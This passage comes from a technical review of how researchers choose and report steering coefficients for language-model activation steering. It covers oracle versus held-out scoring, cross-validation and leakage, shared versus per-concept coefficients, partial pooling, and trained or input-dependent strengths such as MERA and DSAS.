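The gap between the two scores therefore has two parts. Inflation raises the oracle score above μ(α*), and the held-out score falls below μ(α*) because a coefficient chosen on a few prompts is sometimes a poor one.

Either poor choices or inflation can account for more of the gap between the oracle and held-out scores. Suppose there are only two factors, with true scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and that an average of five responses has a standard error of 0.2, with errors independent between factors. Selecting on five prompts gives the worse factor 24% of the time, so the expected held-out score is 1.0 − 0.24·0.2 ≈ 0.952. An oracle that uses all ten prompts has an expected score of about 1.017. The gap is 0.065, of which 0.048 comes from poor choices and 0.017 from inflation. If both factors had a true score of 1.0, neither choice would be poor and the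 whole gap would be inflation.

Apart from sampling error, the expected score with the best factor for each concept lies between the two columns of the earlier table. For RePS on Qwen, the range is 0.947 to 1.138, so the 0.191 difference is an upper limit on the oracle's exaggeration, not an estimate of it. Prompting's 1.060 falls inside this range, so these results can't settle whether RePS with ideal factors would beat prompting there. In the other two rows, prompting scores above even the oracle, so a better search over the same factors would probably not change the ranking.

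These limits apply only to the factors in the grid, and a factor outside it might do better. Bao and colleagues adapted their Qwen grid from published values for a different model, Gemma3-27B, and acknowledge their choices may not be optimal.

Which number is more useful depends on how many trial prompts a user has. A user who picks a factor from five prompts should expect something like the held-out score. A user with hundreds would get closer to μ(α*), and the held-out score from five prompts would underestimate what the vector can do, but even that user should not expect the oracle score.

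Scoring the chosen coefficient on held-out data corrects the bias in its reported score but doesn't improve the choice. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) makes this point about models in general. Another level of cross-validation can remove the bias from the reported score, but the procedure may still overfit the data and choose a model that predicts less well than another. Choosing a better coefficient requires selecting on more prompts or with less noisy scores.

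### Cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every prompt both to choose the coefficient and to test it, but never in the same round. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses this method when steering Gemma-2-9B with autoencoder features on the AxBench task. For each feature, the model answers 20 instructions at 20 strengths, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. Each strength is the value to which the feature is clamped, not a multiple of a vector.

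They evaluate the strengths as follows:

1. Divide the 20 instructions at random into four groups of five.
2. Choose the strength with the highest average overall score on three of the groups, and score it on the fourth.
3. Repeat this until each group has served once as the test set.
4. Do the whole procedure ten times with new random divisions, and average the 40 scores.

Each choice uses 15 instructions, compared with five in AxBench. In the two-factor example above, 15 selection prompts would reduce the expected loss due to poor choices from 0.048 to about 0.022. Averaging over many divisions also removes most of the chance variation from any single division. On Gemma, the RePS score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906 depending on the division.

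The extra rounds need no new text, because the responses at every strength already exist and only the averaging changes. A study with AxBench's ten instructions could do the same by choosing the strength on nine, scoring on the tenth, and rotating which one is held out. However, the ten repeats don't add new data. If the 20 instructions are unusually easy, every division of them is unusually easy too, so the spread of the 40 scores is weak evidence of how the method would do on other instructions.

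A cross-validated score also measures how well the search procedure works on average, rather than how well any one coefficient works, because the 40 rounds may choose several different strengths. Someone who wants to use the feature would then choose a strength using all 20 instructions. That strength should score about the same as the cross-validated average or slightly higher.

The autoencoder features in Jørgensen and Hansen's study did much better than those in AxBench, and some sets came close to the AxBench score for fine-tuning with LoRA. The gain seems to come mostly from how they select and label features rather than from their better procedure for choosing the coefficient. When they tested 100 randomly chosen features with their existing labels from the Neuronpedia database, the results were largely consistent with the low scores in AxBench. They also write that AxBench uses a single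 strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues state that they choose the factor independently for every concept.

A procedure described as cross-validation may not produce a held-out score. Suppose a study computes each coefficient's average score on each of four groups of prompts, averages the four results and reports the coefficient with the highest value. The steering vector is already fixed and nothing is trained on the other groups, so that value is the coefficient's average over all the prompts. Picking the highest one is oracle selection, because the coefficient is chosen and scored on the same prompts.

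To avoid this, the group used to score a coefficient must not be among the groups used to choose it, as in the four steps above. If choosing the coefficient involves cross-validation, for instance building the vector on some prompts and testing it on others, the study needs a second, outer split for the final score. This is called nested cross-validation. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, it is the practice Cawley and Talbot's paper is best known for.

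An inflated score can still be useful for choosing a coefficient. If luck raises every coefficient's score by the same amount, the same coefficient still scores highest. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* likewise concludes that unbiased estimates help in evaluating a given model but aren't necessarily important for selecting one. So a study can choose its final coefficient on all its prompts, provided that it obtains the score it reports separately.

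### A strength chosen outside the cross-validation

Xenos and colleagues cross-validate some settings but not others. Their method, CCS, has two extra settings: the number of directions it keeps, k, and the weight it gives to suppressing shared variation, r. They choose both for each concept by three-fold cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, with a majority vote over the folds.

For the emotion and personality tasks, they then take the strength with the highest score and state that it "is therefore not itself cross-validated", so the strength in those results is an oracle choice. The vote may also cause leakage. Three-fold cross-validation uses each prompt to choose the settings in two of the three folds, so a final score over all the prompts would include prompts that were used to choose k and r.

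Choosing the strength on the test data probably matters little for the emotion task, because each emotion has 55 prompts. If the judge's ratings of single texts have a standard deviation of 20 on the 100-point scale, an average over 55 has a standard error of 2.7. Even with 11 equally good strengths and independent errors, picking the highest score would inflate it by only about 4 points. CCS scored 80.1 on Qwen3-8B and 89.4 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 63.1 and 78.9 for the best other steering method. The other methods' strengths were also chosen by the highest score, which should cancel much of the inflation when the methods are compared.

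Chance can raise scores more on AxBench, which has ten instructions per concept. With the earlier standard error of 0.23, choosing the best of 11 equally good strengths could inflate a score by up to 0.37, which is more than CCS's lead of 0.28 to 0.32 over the best steering baseline. Most of this inflation should again cancel when methods are compared. The inflation from choosing k and r cancels less, because most of the other methods don't have those settings.

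Xenos and colleagues also report CCS with k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, which helps separate these effects. On Gemma, this version scored 0.70 on AxBench, compared with 0.84 for the fully tuned version and 0.53 for the best baseline. So more than half of the lead over the baseline remains without tuning k and r for each concept. The other 0.14 is a mix of better settings and luck. Even if they picked this default after seeing the results, a single pair of values for all concepts can't be fitted to the noise in each concept's score.

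Their experiment with 20-turn conversations is further evidence that CCS's lead is real. They chose the settings on the first turn, so the user's later messages didn't affect the choice. Over the last three turns, 80% of replies with CCS were both fluent and on concept, compared with 37% for the next-best steering method. The test isn't fully independent, because the later replies build on the first one.

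The term "held-out" can mislead, because a study can hold out concepts without holding out prompts. Xenos and colleagues describe their 50 AxBench concepts as held-out. Using new concepts guards against designing a method around particular topics, but it doesn't prevent inflated scores if the study chooses each concept's strength on the same prompts used to score it.

### Test questions that reappear in tuning

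Kelkar and colleagues separate tuning questions from the 150 test questions within each random seed. But they use the coefficient that wins most often across the five tuning seeds for all three test seeds, so a test question under one seed can be a tuning question under another. By their reconstruction, 19, 18 and 22 of the 150 test questions in the three test seeds were also tuning questions, so 85 to 88% were held out. They haven't measured how this overlap affects their results.

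The selection bias is probably small. Only the recurring questions can contribute to it, so a leak of about 15% should inflate the result by roughly 15% as much as choosing on all 150 questions would. The vote over five tuning seeds also reduces the influence of any one question. And because the grid is coarse, the best value usually has a clearer lead than it would in a fine grid.

The agreement between the three test seeds is weaker evidence than it looks. On Gemma, the Skeptic vector's effect had a standard deviation of only 0.013 across the seeds. But the benchmark has 300 distinct questions, so three test sets of 150 must share many of them and should give similar results. Setting aside one test set before any tuning would have prevented the leak, and resampling its questions would have given a better estimate of the uncertainty.

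Test data can also leak into decisions made before the sweep. Bao and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own vectors on three concepts, some of which are also among the benchmark's 500. Three concepts out of 500 can hardly affect the average. Jørgensen and Hansen made more such decisions, because they adjusted the thresholds of their labelling method by hand to raise the concept ratings. They did this only at layer 32 and with data from seven question-and-answer forums, and held out layer 17 and four other forums. Readers can therefore compare results from the layer and forums used for tuning with results from those held out. Splitting the prompts within a single sweep can't provide this comparison.

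## One coefficient for each concept or one for all

Researchers also have to decide how many concepts, tasks and models will share a coefficient. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues choose a separate coefficient for each of 500 concepts, for every method and layer, and base each choice on five instructions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses α = 3 for all six of its models. A shared coefficient can be based on many prompts but is wrong for many concepts, while a separate one can fit its concept but may be wrong if it is based on only five prompts.

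### What a score means at each scope

The narrowest scope for choosing a coefficient is a single question. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) steers models toward 512 concepts and tests each with five questions. GPT-4o marks every answer 1 or 0 for the concept, and the study counts the highest mark that any coefficient earns on each question. If five coefficients each succeed on a given question 30% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. The study's measure is therefore an oracle score, which describes a user who generates an answer at every coefficient and keeps one that worked, rather than one who sets the coefficient before asking.

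Tallini and colleagues choose one value for each method, model and task. Each task involves only one behavior, so this scope is about as narrow as AxBench's, but they use far more data to choose the value (1,000 validation prompts for the film reviews, for example). *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering's side effects on other safety-related behavior, also tunes the value for each method, model and target. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* tunes it for each model and country, because the same value could be too weak for one country and too strong for another.

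Scores at these scopes show what a vector can do after tuning, and a user with a new concept has to repeat the tuning to get a similar result. A fixed default shows what a user gets without tuning, provided the researchers didn't pick it by looking at the test results. It can support a claim that steering can cause some behavior, since a better coefficient would only strengthen the effect, but not a claim that a concept resists steering. The same α may also be a different treatment in different models. In the misalignment study, α = 3 applies at two layers of Qwen3.5-9B but at four layers of Qwen3.5-27B.

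Whether concepts share a coefficient can also change which method performs better. On the emotion task of Xenos and colleagues, PCA has a worse trade-off curve than ordinary difference-in-means when all seven emotions share a strength, but a slightly better one when each emotion has its own. They explain that PCA's best strength varies more between emotions, so it gains more from separate tuning. Difference-in-means is probably the better choice for a user who wants one setting for every emotion.

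### When a shared value wins

Suppose three concepts have best coefficients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and missing the best coefficient by d lowers the score by d², so a miss of 0.5 lowers it by 0.25. Suppose also that estimating the best coefficient from n prompts gives an error variance of 0.45/n, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 with five prompts.

If each concept uses its own estimate, the expected loss is just the error variance:

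loss with separate values = 0.45/n

If all three use the average of the estimates, the errors partly cancel, but the shared value is wrong for the outer two concepts:

loss with a shared value = V + 0.45/(3n)

Here V is the average squared distance of the true best values from their mean, (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3 ≈ 0.027. A shared coefficient is better when V is smaller than two-thirds of 0.45/n, which holds for up to 11 prompts per concept. The last column of the table covers partial pooling, a compromise between one shared coefficient and a separate one for each concept.

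| Best coefficients | Prompts per concept | Loss with separate values | Loss with a shared value | Loss with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 5 | 0.090 | 0.057 | 0.048 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 20 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 50 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 | 5 | 0.090 | 0.270 | 0.078 |

In the last row, the concepts differ so much that separate coefficients work better even with only two prompts per concept. Sharing one coefficient would do slightly better on a benchmark with hundreds of concepts than in this example, because the error in the shared coefficient almost disappears. With the narrower spread, sharing would then be better with up to 16 prompts per concept.

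Real score curves aren't so smooth. If one concept has a narrow usable range and the shared coefficient falls outside it, that concept's score can drop to zero instead of declining a little, and the loss from sharing is then larger than the formula predicts. Some concepts' scores may also fall a lot even when the average loss is small, so a study that shares a coefficient should report the score for each concept.

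### Partial pooling

Partial pooling moves each concept's estimate part of the way toward the average of all the estimates:

α for the concept = average + w·(the concept's own estimate − average)

In the example, the best weight is

w = V / (V + ⅔·0.45/n)

which is 0.31 with five prompts and 0.82 with fifty. If the average is 1.0 and five prompts suggest 1.4 for some concept, the concept gets 1.12. With fifty prompts it would get about 1.33. A real study doesn't know V, but it can estimate it. The variance of the separately chosen coefficients contains both V and the noise, and choosing again on random subsets of the prompts shows roughly how large the noise is.

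No steering study appears to have applied partial pooling to the coefficient, although an ordinary sweep would provide enough data. The closest approach shares some settings across concepts and tunes others for each concept. Xenos and colleagues test three versions of their method, CCS, all with a separate strength for each concept. On AxBench with Llama, the score is 0.61 when concepts share both of the other settings, the number of directions k and the suppression weight r. Tuning r for each concept raises the score to 0.75, and tuning k as well raises it to 0.78. On Gemma, sharing k alone lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.82. Some of each gain from tuning is probably luck, but sharing k clearly does little harm.

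### How much the best value varies between concepts

Xenos and colleagues also list the strength they selected for each of 50 AxBench concepts, as a fraction of the activation's length. The table summarizes their lists for CCS and for difference-in-means.

| Model | CCS: mean ± standard deviation | CCS: concepts between 0.5 and 0.7 | Difference-in-means: mean ± standard deviation | Difference-in-means: concepts at 0.1 |
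|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 ± 0.16 | 37 | 0.46 ± 0.31 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 ± 0.21 | 32 | 0.62 ± 0.35 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 ± 0.17 | 31 | 0.65 ± 0.29 | 5 |

The wide spread for difference-in-means doesn't necessarily mean the concepts need very different strengths. When a vector fails at every strength, all the scores are close to the unsteered score, so the strength with the highest score is arbitrary. This probably explains many of the values at 0.1, the smallest nonzero strength. For a concept about Java output commands on Llama, the selected strength is 0.7 for CCS and 0 or 0.1 for the five other additive and interpolating methods. Selected coefficients are therefore hard to interpret without the scores they were selected on.

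The narrower spread for CCS is also partly noise, since each choice uses only ten instructions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, Xenos and colleagues selected strengths separately on two parts of the data. The CCS values were 0.6 and 0.8 on Llama, 0.7 and 0.9 on Qwen, and 0.4 and 0.8 on Gemma. These gaps are as large as the typical differences between AxBench concepts, even though both parts have the same target. The vectors also differ somewhat between the parts, because the selected values of k, and in one case r, were different. For difference-in-means, the selected strength was the same on both parts for every model.

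Some of the variation between concepts looks real. Prepositions got CCS strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 on the three models, and the word "what" got 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, all well below average. But across all 50 concepts, the strengths on Llama correlate only weakly with those on Gemma (about 0.2) and Qwen (about 0.3). Either the best strength for a concept depends mostly on the model, or the selected values are mostly noise. Either way, a concept's coefficient on one model is a poor predictor of its coefficient on another.

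### When to choose again

A coefficient needs a new search whenever the model, the layer, the steering method, the data used to compute the vector or the set of steered tokens changes. There is less reason to search again if only the concept changes. The CCS results suggest that in this case an existing value, expressed relative to activation length, is a reasonable starting point, and that a search using a handful of prompts may not improve on it.

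Changing the model has the largest effect on the coefficient. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steer with autoencoder features combined into vectors of length 1. For reducing toxicity, evoking fear and evoking sadness, they chose coefficients of 2, 2.5 and 2 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 35, 30 and 35 on Gemma-2 2B. Using one task's coefficient for another on the same model would change it by at most a quarter, but using one model's coefficient on the other would make it wrong by a factor of 12 or more.

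Siu and colleagues use the same two models and also rescale their vectors to length 1, but test only whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. On Gemma, the largest of these is a tenth of the smallest value that Eshraghi and colleagues chose. The layers and tasks differ, and Siu and colleagues discard settings that change the output probabilities too much on ordinary prompts, so larger values might have failed anyway. Still, the methods that add a vector may have been applied too weakly on Gemma. The limited range didn't affect the two methods that did best on refusal and bias, which have no coefficient and instead remove or reset a component of the activation.

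A separate range for each model doesn't fully solve this problem if the range comes from a different method. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) tunes several baselines over ranges published for one of them, ODESteer: 20–23 on Falcon, 3–4 on Mistral, 4–6 on Llama and 13–16 on Qwen. It also tries a strength of 1 on every model. A baseline that works best at 8 on Falcon would therefore look worse than it is. The paper finds that the best strength depends on both the model and the method.

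Even models from one family can be hard to compare at a fixed coefficient. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that, with a raw coefficient, the effect of steering appears to grow steadily with model size in the Qwen3 family. The paper describes this growth as only apparent and says that a raw coefficient isn't a comparable unit of intervention.

Bas and Novak found that, for their vegan persona, the best value also rises with the number of examples used to compute the vector. Part of the reason may be the vector's length. They report that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrinks as the number of examples grows, as it does when noise averages out. Suppose the true difference has length 3 and the noise, at right angles to it, has length 4, so the vector has length 5. With 16 times as many examples, the noise has length 1, the vector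 has length √10 ≈ 3.16, and α has to be 1.58 times larger for a push of the same size. A less noisy vector may also work with a larger push, but separating the two effects would require comparing vectors of equal length.

This dependence creates a small problem for studies that rebuild the vector after tuning the coefficient. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* builds a preliminary vector from 180 examples, chooses α on 120 others, and then rebuilds the vector from all 300 without changing α. If the pattern Bas and Novak found holds there, α is slightly too low for the final vector.

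The best coefficient also depends on the source of the examples. When Tallini and colleagues fitted LocUS to human-written comments instead of the models' own completions, the coefficient selected for reducing toxicity fell from 1 to 0.5 on Mistral and from 0.75 to 0.5 on Llama, but rose from 0.75 to 1 on DeepSeek.

The number of steered tokens affects the best coefficient more predictably. Eshraghi and colleagues steer each token with probability p, and find that the best coefficient rises as p falls. In their main comparison, though, they keep the coefficient that was best for steering every token. On Gemma, that coefficient raised the probability of fear by 0.251 at p = 0.9 but by only 0.108 at p = 0.5. Searching for a new coefficient at p = 0.5 would probably recover some of the difference, so the comparison understates what sparse steering can do.

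A statistic that predicted the right coefficient would make these searches unnecessary, but the distance between the positive and negative examples looks unpromising as a predictor. Across 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between this distance and how well steering worked. They conclude that simple vector statistics can't be used to choose coefficients in advance. This evidence is indirect because they compared the distance with the average trait score, not the best coefficient.

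### The dispute over AxBench's scope

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues select the steering strength "independently for every concept". Jørgensen and Hansen mistakenly write that the selected strength "is used across all features". The mistake is easy to make because the AxBench passage on splitting the instructions mentions only "the best factor", and the statement about concepts comes later, with the results.

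So a separate strength for each feature can't explain why Jørgensen and Hansen got higher scores than AxBench. Their control with randomly chosen features also supports this, because each of those features had its own strength too and they still scored low.

AxBench multiplies the steering factor by each concept's maximal activation, so the steering strength would still have varied between concepts with a single factor for all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to absolute values without scaling them this way, so they had more reason to tune each feature separately.

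### Unequal search effort for prompts

Jørgensen and Hansen report a plain average for prompting because it has "no parameters to select". That is true of a fixed prompt, but researchers could also search over wordings, as they do over coefficients. In AxBench, a language model writes one prompt for each concept, while every steering method gets the best of 14 factors. Testing on held-out instructions removes the part of steering's advantage that is due to chance, but keeps the real benefit of fitting the factor to the concept.

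An equal search would give prompting 14 wordings per concept, choose one on the same five instructions and score it on the other five. How much this would help depends on how much the wordings really differ. Let s be the standard deviation of their true average scores, and let 0.33 be the standard error of an average over five responses, as in the earlier example where 60% of responses score 1.5. If both the true differences and the errors follow bell curves, the expected gain on new instructions is

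gain = 1.70·s² / √(s² + 0.33²)

This is about 0.05 for s = 0.1 and 0.34 for s = 0.3. Five noisy responses are too few to distinguish between wordings of nearly equal quality, but enough to identify a much better one.

AxBench's main result holds despite the unequal effort, because prompting won without a search. Prompting averaged 0.894, against 0.543 for the best steering method, and a search would probably have widened the gap. The unequal effort matters more when steering scores higher, as in the emotion task of Xenos and colleagues, where CCS beats prompting by 13.8 points on Qwen and 12.7 on Gemma. The search for CCS covered 11 strengths for each emotion, as well as several values of k and r, while prompting used a short instruction. The judge rated how intense the emotion was, so a more forceful instruction might have narrowed the gap.

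A few studies try more than one prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests prompting with no examples and with three. On Gemma-2-9B these scored 3.10 and 3.12, compared with 2.56 for the best steering method, so adding examples made little difference. But the paper tests only these two versions. It also finds that steering can match or beat prompting on the broadest concepts, where a better prompt could change the ranking.

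Eshraghi and colleagues come closer to an equal search. They tried a range of wordings for reducing toxicity, from a simple instruction to a list of strict rules, and kept the one with the lowest toxicity on held-out prompts that still gave coherent text. They refined the emotion prompt in a similar way. Steering a random subset of tokens still beat prompting in five of six combinations of model and task. But they don't report how many wordings they tried, and they used one prompt template for both fear and sadness but a separate coefficient for each. The models also appear not to be instruction-tuned, and such models often continue a prompt instead of obeying it. Searching over instructions can't fully make up for that, so the result is weak evidence about how steering compares with prompting in a chat model.

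## Training or adapting the coefficient instead of searching for it

Every new steering vector needs its own search, and a search with five prompts often yields a poor coefficient. Researchers have tried to avoid the search by training the vector to work at many coefficients, learning the coefficient together with the vector, or computing a strength from each input.

### Training a vector at random coefficients

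Difference-in-means computes a steering vector from averages, but a vector can also be trained. Training with the language-modeling objective starts from a random vector, steers the model with it, and adjusts the vector step by step to make example responses containing the concept more likely. The coefficient has to be set to some value during training, and AxBench always used 1.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, draw it at random instead. For Gemma-2 models, each training step uses one of ten factors, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, so training looks for the vector v that minimizes

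average over α of loss(h + αv)

They call this factor sampling. They use it with the language-modeling objective and with their own, RePS, which trains the steered model to prefer a response with the concept over one without it.

Sampling the factors helps partly because it changes the size of the training steps. Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes each entry of the vector by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries per activation, so at a learning rate of 0.04 one step moves v by at most about 0.04·√2304 ≈ 1.9. This changes the push on the activation, αv, by the same amount at α = 1 and by up to about 19 at α = 10. The trained vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, and Wu, Yu and colleagues chose factors that bring αv to roughly the length of the model's activations. At α = 1, v itself has to grow to that length. Their tuning runs also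 gave much more consistent scores with sampled factors than without.

Factor sampling still requires a search after training. Wu, Yu and colleagues choose among 14 factors from 2 to 50 for each concept, using the AxBench procedure. The range of training factors also has to suit the model. Wu, Yu and colleagues use factors ten times larger for Gemma-3. On Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues first tried training factors from 60 to 600 and got overall scores of about 0.41 for language modeling and 0.56 for RePS. They settled on 20 to 200, and those vectors scored 0.798 and 0.947 on the benchmark. The early scores may come from fewer concepts, but the gap is large.

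### Learning the coefficient along with the vector

Bao and colleagues train α and v as separate parameters, so they don't need to select the final α. The two multiply into a single vector, z = αv, but keeping them separate during training lets each have its own learning rate and starting size.

A training step that changes α by Δα and v by Δv changes the push by

Δz = Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

Bao and colleagues study how these terms behave as the model's width n, the number of entries in an activation, becomes very large. The entries of an ordinary activation stay about the same size at any width. If the entries of the push did not, the push would become either negligible or far larger than the activation. Bao and colleagues therefore require that the size of the entries in all three terms not depend on n.

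Adam rescales gradients to a size of about 1, so Δα is about η_α, the learning rate of the coefficient, and each entry of Δv is about η_v, the learning rate of the vector. The last term is then about η_α·η_v, which stays constant only if the two rates are inversely proportional. If a wider model needs half the η_v, η_α must double. A common initialization gives the entries of v a size of 1/√n, which keeps the length of v near 1. If η_v also scales as 1/√n, η_α has to grow in proportion to √n.

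The theory is less definite about the starting value of α. It requires only that this value grow no faster than √n. A small starting value also satisfies its conditions, because training soon brings α up to the scale of its learning rate. Bao and colleagues use the fastest growth allowed, α₀ = β√n, and tune the constant β.

The main argument for starting with a large α is that training lasts only about a hundred steps, and the term α·Δv is tiny while α is small. On Gemma-2-2B with η_v = 0.04, the first step can change the push by about 1.9 if α₀ = 1, but by about 184 if α₀ = 96 (the value for β = 2). In a search on ten concepts per model, the highest concept scores came with β above 1 and η_α above η_v.

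The procedure is:

1. Draw each entry of v from a bell curve with variance λ/n, where λ is another tuned constant, and set α = β√n.
2. Steer the model with αv on a batch of training examples and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradients for v and α, and let Adam rescale them to g_v and g_α.
4. Update both: v ← v − η_v·g_v and α ← α − η_α·g_α.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps, then steer with the final α and v.

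The table gives overall AxBench scores on 500 concepts.

| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling, fixed factor of 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Language modeling, sampling and selection | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Language modeling, joint training | 0.736 | 0.821 |
| RePS, sampling and selection | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| RePS, joint training | 0.769 | 0.886 |

The increase from the first row to the second overstates the effect of sampling, because the rows differ in other ways. The first row comes from AxBench, whose smallest test factor was probably too strong for these vectors, and the second also reflects a new search over training settings.

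The gains from joint training are smaller. For language-modeling vectors, the gain of 0.073 on the 2B model is about three standard errors, if the published scores vary across concepts as much as the new ones. The gain of 0.033 on the 9B model is only about 1.3 standard errors. For RePS on the 9B model, the result is effectively a tie, because the joint-training score of 0.886 lies between the published score of 0.892 and the replicated score of 0.877.

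With more than five prompts per concept, a search might overtake joint training, since the RePS oracle score on the 9B model was 1.022.

### How far the learned coefficient moves

Judging by the settings Bao and colleagues list, α often barely changes during training. For language-modeling vectors on Gemma-2-9B, the width is 3,584 and β is 2, so α starts at about 120. Training runs for 108 steps (18 passes through 72 examples in batches of 12). With η_α = 0.1, α can change by at most about 11, or 9% of its starting value. For RePS on Qwen2.5-32B, the limit is about 4%.

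Bao and colleagues also report that the learned coefficients differ little between concepts, except on Gemma-2-2B. On that model, they trained α for the language-modeling vectors with a learning rate of 1, ten times the rate they used on the 9B model.

The vectors can still adapt to each concept, because the length of v changes during training and lengthening v has the same effect as increasing α. But the α a user ends up with is close to its starting value, which Bao and colleagues found by searching.

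The scaling theory doesn't replace that search either. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B, √n grows by a factor of only 1.5, while neighboring values of η_α in the search grid differ by a factor of 2 or 10. The final settings for RePS on Qwen were β = 1, η_α = 0.01 and η_v = 0.04, which go against the advice to give the coefficient a larger starting value and a higher learning rate.

### Solving for the smallest sufficient push

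A trained coefficient is still the same for every prompt, although some prompts need a stronger push than others. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, introduced a method called MERA that computes the strength from the activation itself. It uses a linear probe that predicts the model's error:

e(h) = w·h + b

where w and b are the probe's fitted weights. MERA then looks for the shortest shift δ that brings the predicted error down to a limit c. If e(h) is already at or below c, it leaves the activation alone. Otherwise the solution is

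δ = −((e(h) − c)/‖w‖²)·w

No shorter shift would be enough, because moving a distance d changes the prediction by at most d‖w‖, and only a move parallel to w changes it that much. In the steering equation, v is −w rescaled to length 1, and the coefficient is (e(h) − c)/‖w‖.

Suppose ‖w‖ = 0.05 and three activations have predicted errors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. With the limit c = 0.4, MERA moves the first by 10 and the second by 2, and leaves the third unchanged. With c = 0.2, it moves them by 14, 6 and 2. So the limit works much like a global strength, because lowering it moves every activation that was already being steered farther and starts steering some that weren't.

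The guarantee applies to the probe's prediction, not to the model's behavior. A large shift can produce the required prediction and still ruin the text. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out that MERA is mainly for supervised tasks and that its original evaluation has no measure of text quality.

### Scaling the push token by token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, tested MERA on open-ended text alongside a method of their own, DSAS. DSAS takes an existing steering method and adds a gate g(h), a number between 0 and 1 that decides how much of the intervention each token gets:

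h ← (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h; λ)

Here T is the existing method and λ is its global strength. If T adds λv, the formula reduces to h + g(h)·λv, so each token has its own coefficient, g(h)·λ. With λ = 2, a token with a gate of 0.9 gets a coefficient of 1.8, and one with a gate of 0.1 gets 0.2.

The gate is a logistic classifier at each steered layer:

g(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

For toxicity, the classifier learns to separate 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones. It trains on each sentence's average activation, because nobody has labeled which tokens make a sentence toxic, and then scores single tokens during generation. Its output is the probability that a token resembles toxic text, which doesn't necessarily match how strongly the token should be steered. MERA steers more strongly as the predicted error grows, while DSAS caps the strength at λ for every token.

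The table shows average toxicity, in percent, on prompts designed to provoke toxic text. CAA is difference-in-means steering, and ITI steers along the direction of a linear classifier.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
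| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Every entry had to keep perplexity on Wikipedia text within 5% of the unsteered model's and lose no more than 3% of its MMLU accuracy. On the 7B model, MMLU accuracy was 74.2% without steering, 72.1% with MERA, 73.1% with CAA alone and 73.0% with CAA plus DSAS. Perplexity rose from 10.7 to between 11.0 and 11.1 for all three.

DSAS lowered toxicity in all six comparisons. MERA beat ITI, the most similar fixed-coefficient method, on all three models, but beat CAA on only one. A good vector with a fixed coefficient can therefore do as well as a less suitable vector whose coefficient is computed for each input.

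Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the operating points in the table to minimize the same toxicity score they report, so all the steered results are oracle scores. This should affect the methods about equally. DSAS also does better in their plots of the whole trade-off, which don't depend on one chosen point.

The gate protects text that doesn't need steering. In one example, a model steered away from bananas was given the start of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With ordinary CAA at λ = 1, it continued with a passage about programming. With DSAS at λ = 2, it continued with a story about an old man and his children. However, the gate doesn't prevent damage where it opens. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, DSAS removed the bananas, but its CAA version continued with fragments about text files.

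### When a gate is worth adding

A fair test compares gated and ungated steering at strengths that have equal side effects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does this for vectors that make a model answer "unknown" to questions it can't answer, matching side effects on a reference group of questions. Steering raised abstention on uncertain errors by 29 percentage points with the gate and 25 without it on a LLaMA model, 25 and 12 on Qwen, and 17 and 15 on Gemma. The gate helped on all three models, but the gain was large only on Qwen.

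For the AxBench task, Wu, Yu and colleagues trained one gate that computes a factor from each token's activation and another that picks a factor from a short list. Neither improved scores by a meaningful amount, and both added computation. This is probably because AxBench calls for the concept in every response, so no prompts need to be left alone, whereas a toxicity filter should do nothing most of the time.

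### The tuning that remains

Joint training requires tuning the training settings once for each model and layer, instead of searching for a factor for each vector. Bao and colleagues estimate that this takes less searching overall after about 55 vectors. They assume four candidate values for each training setting, which gives 4⁵ − 4⁴ = 768 extra tuning runs, and divide that by the 14 factors that a search would test for each vector.

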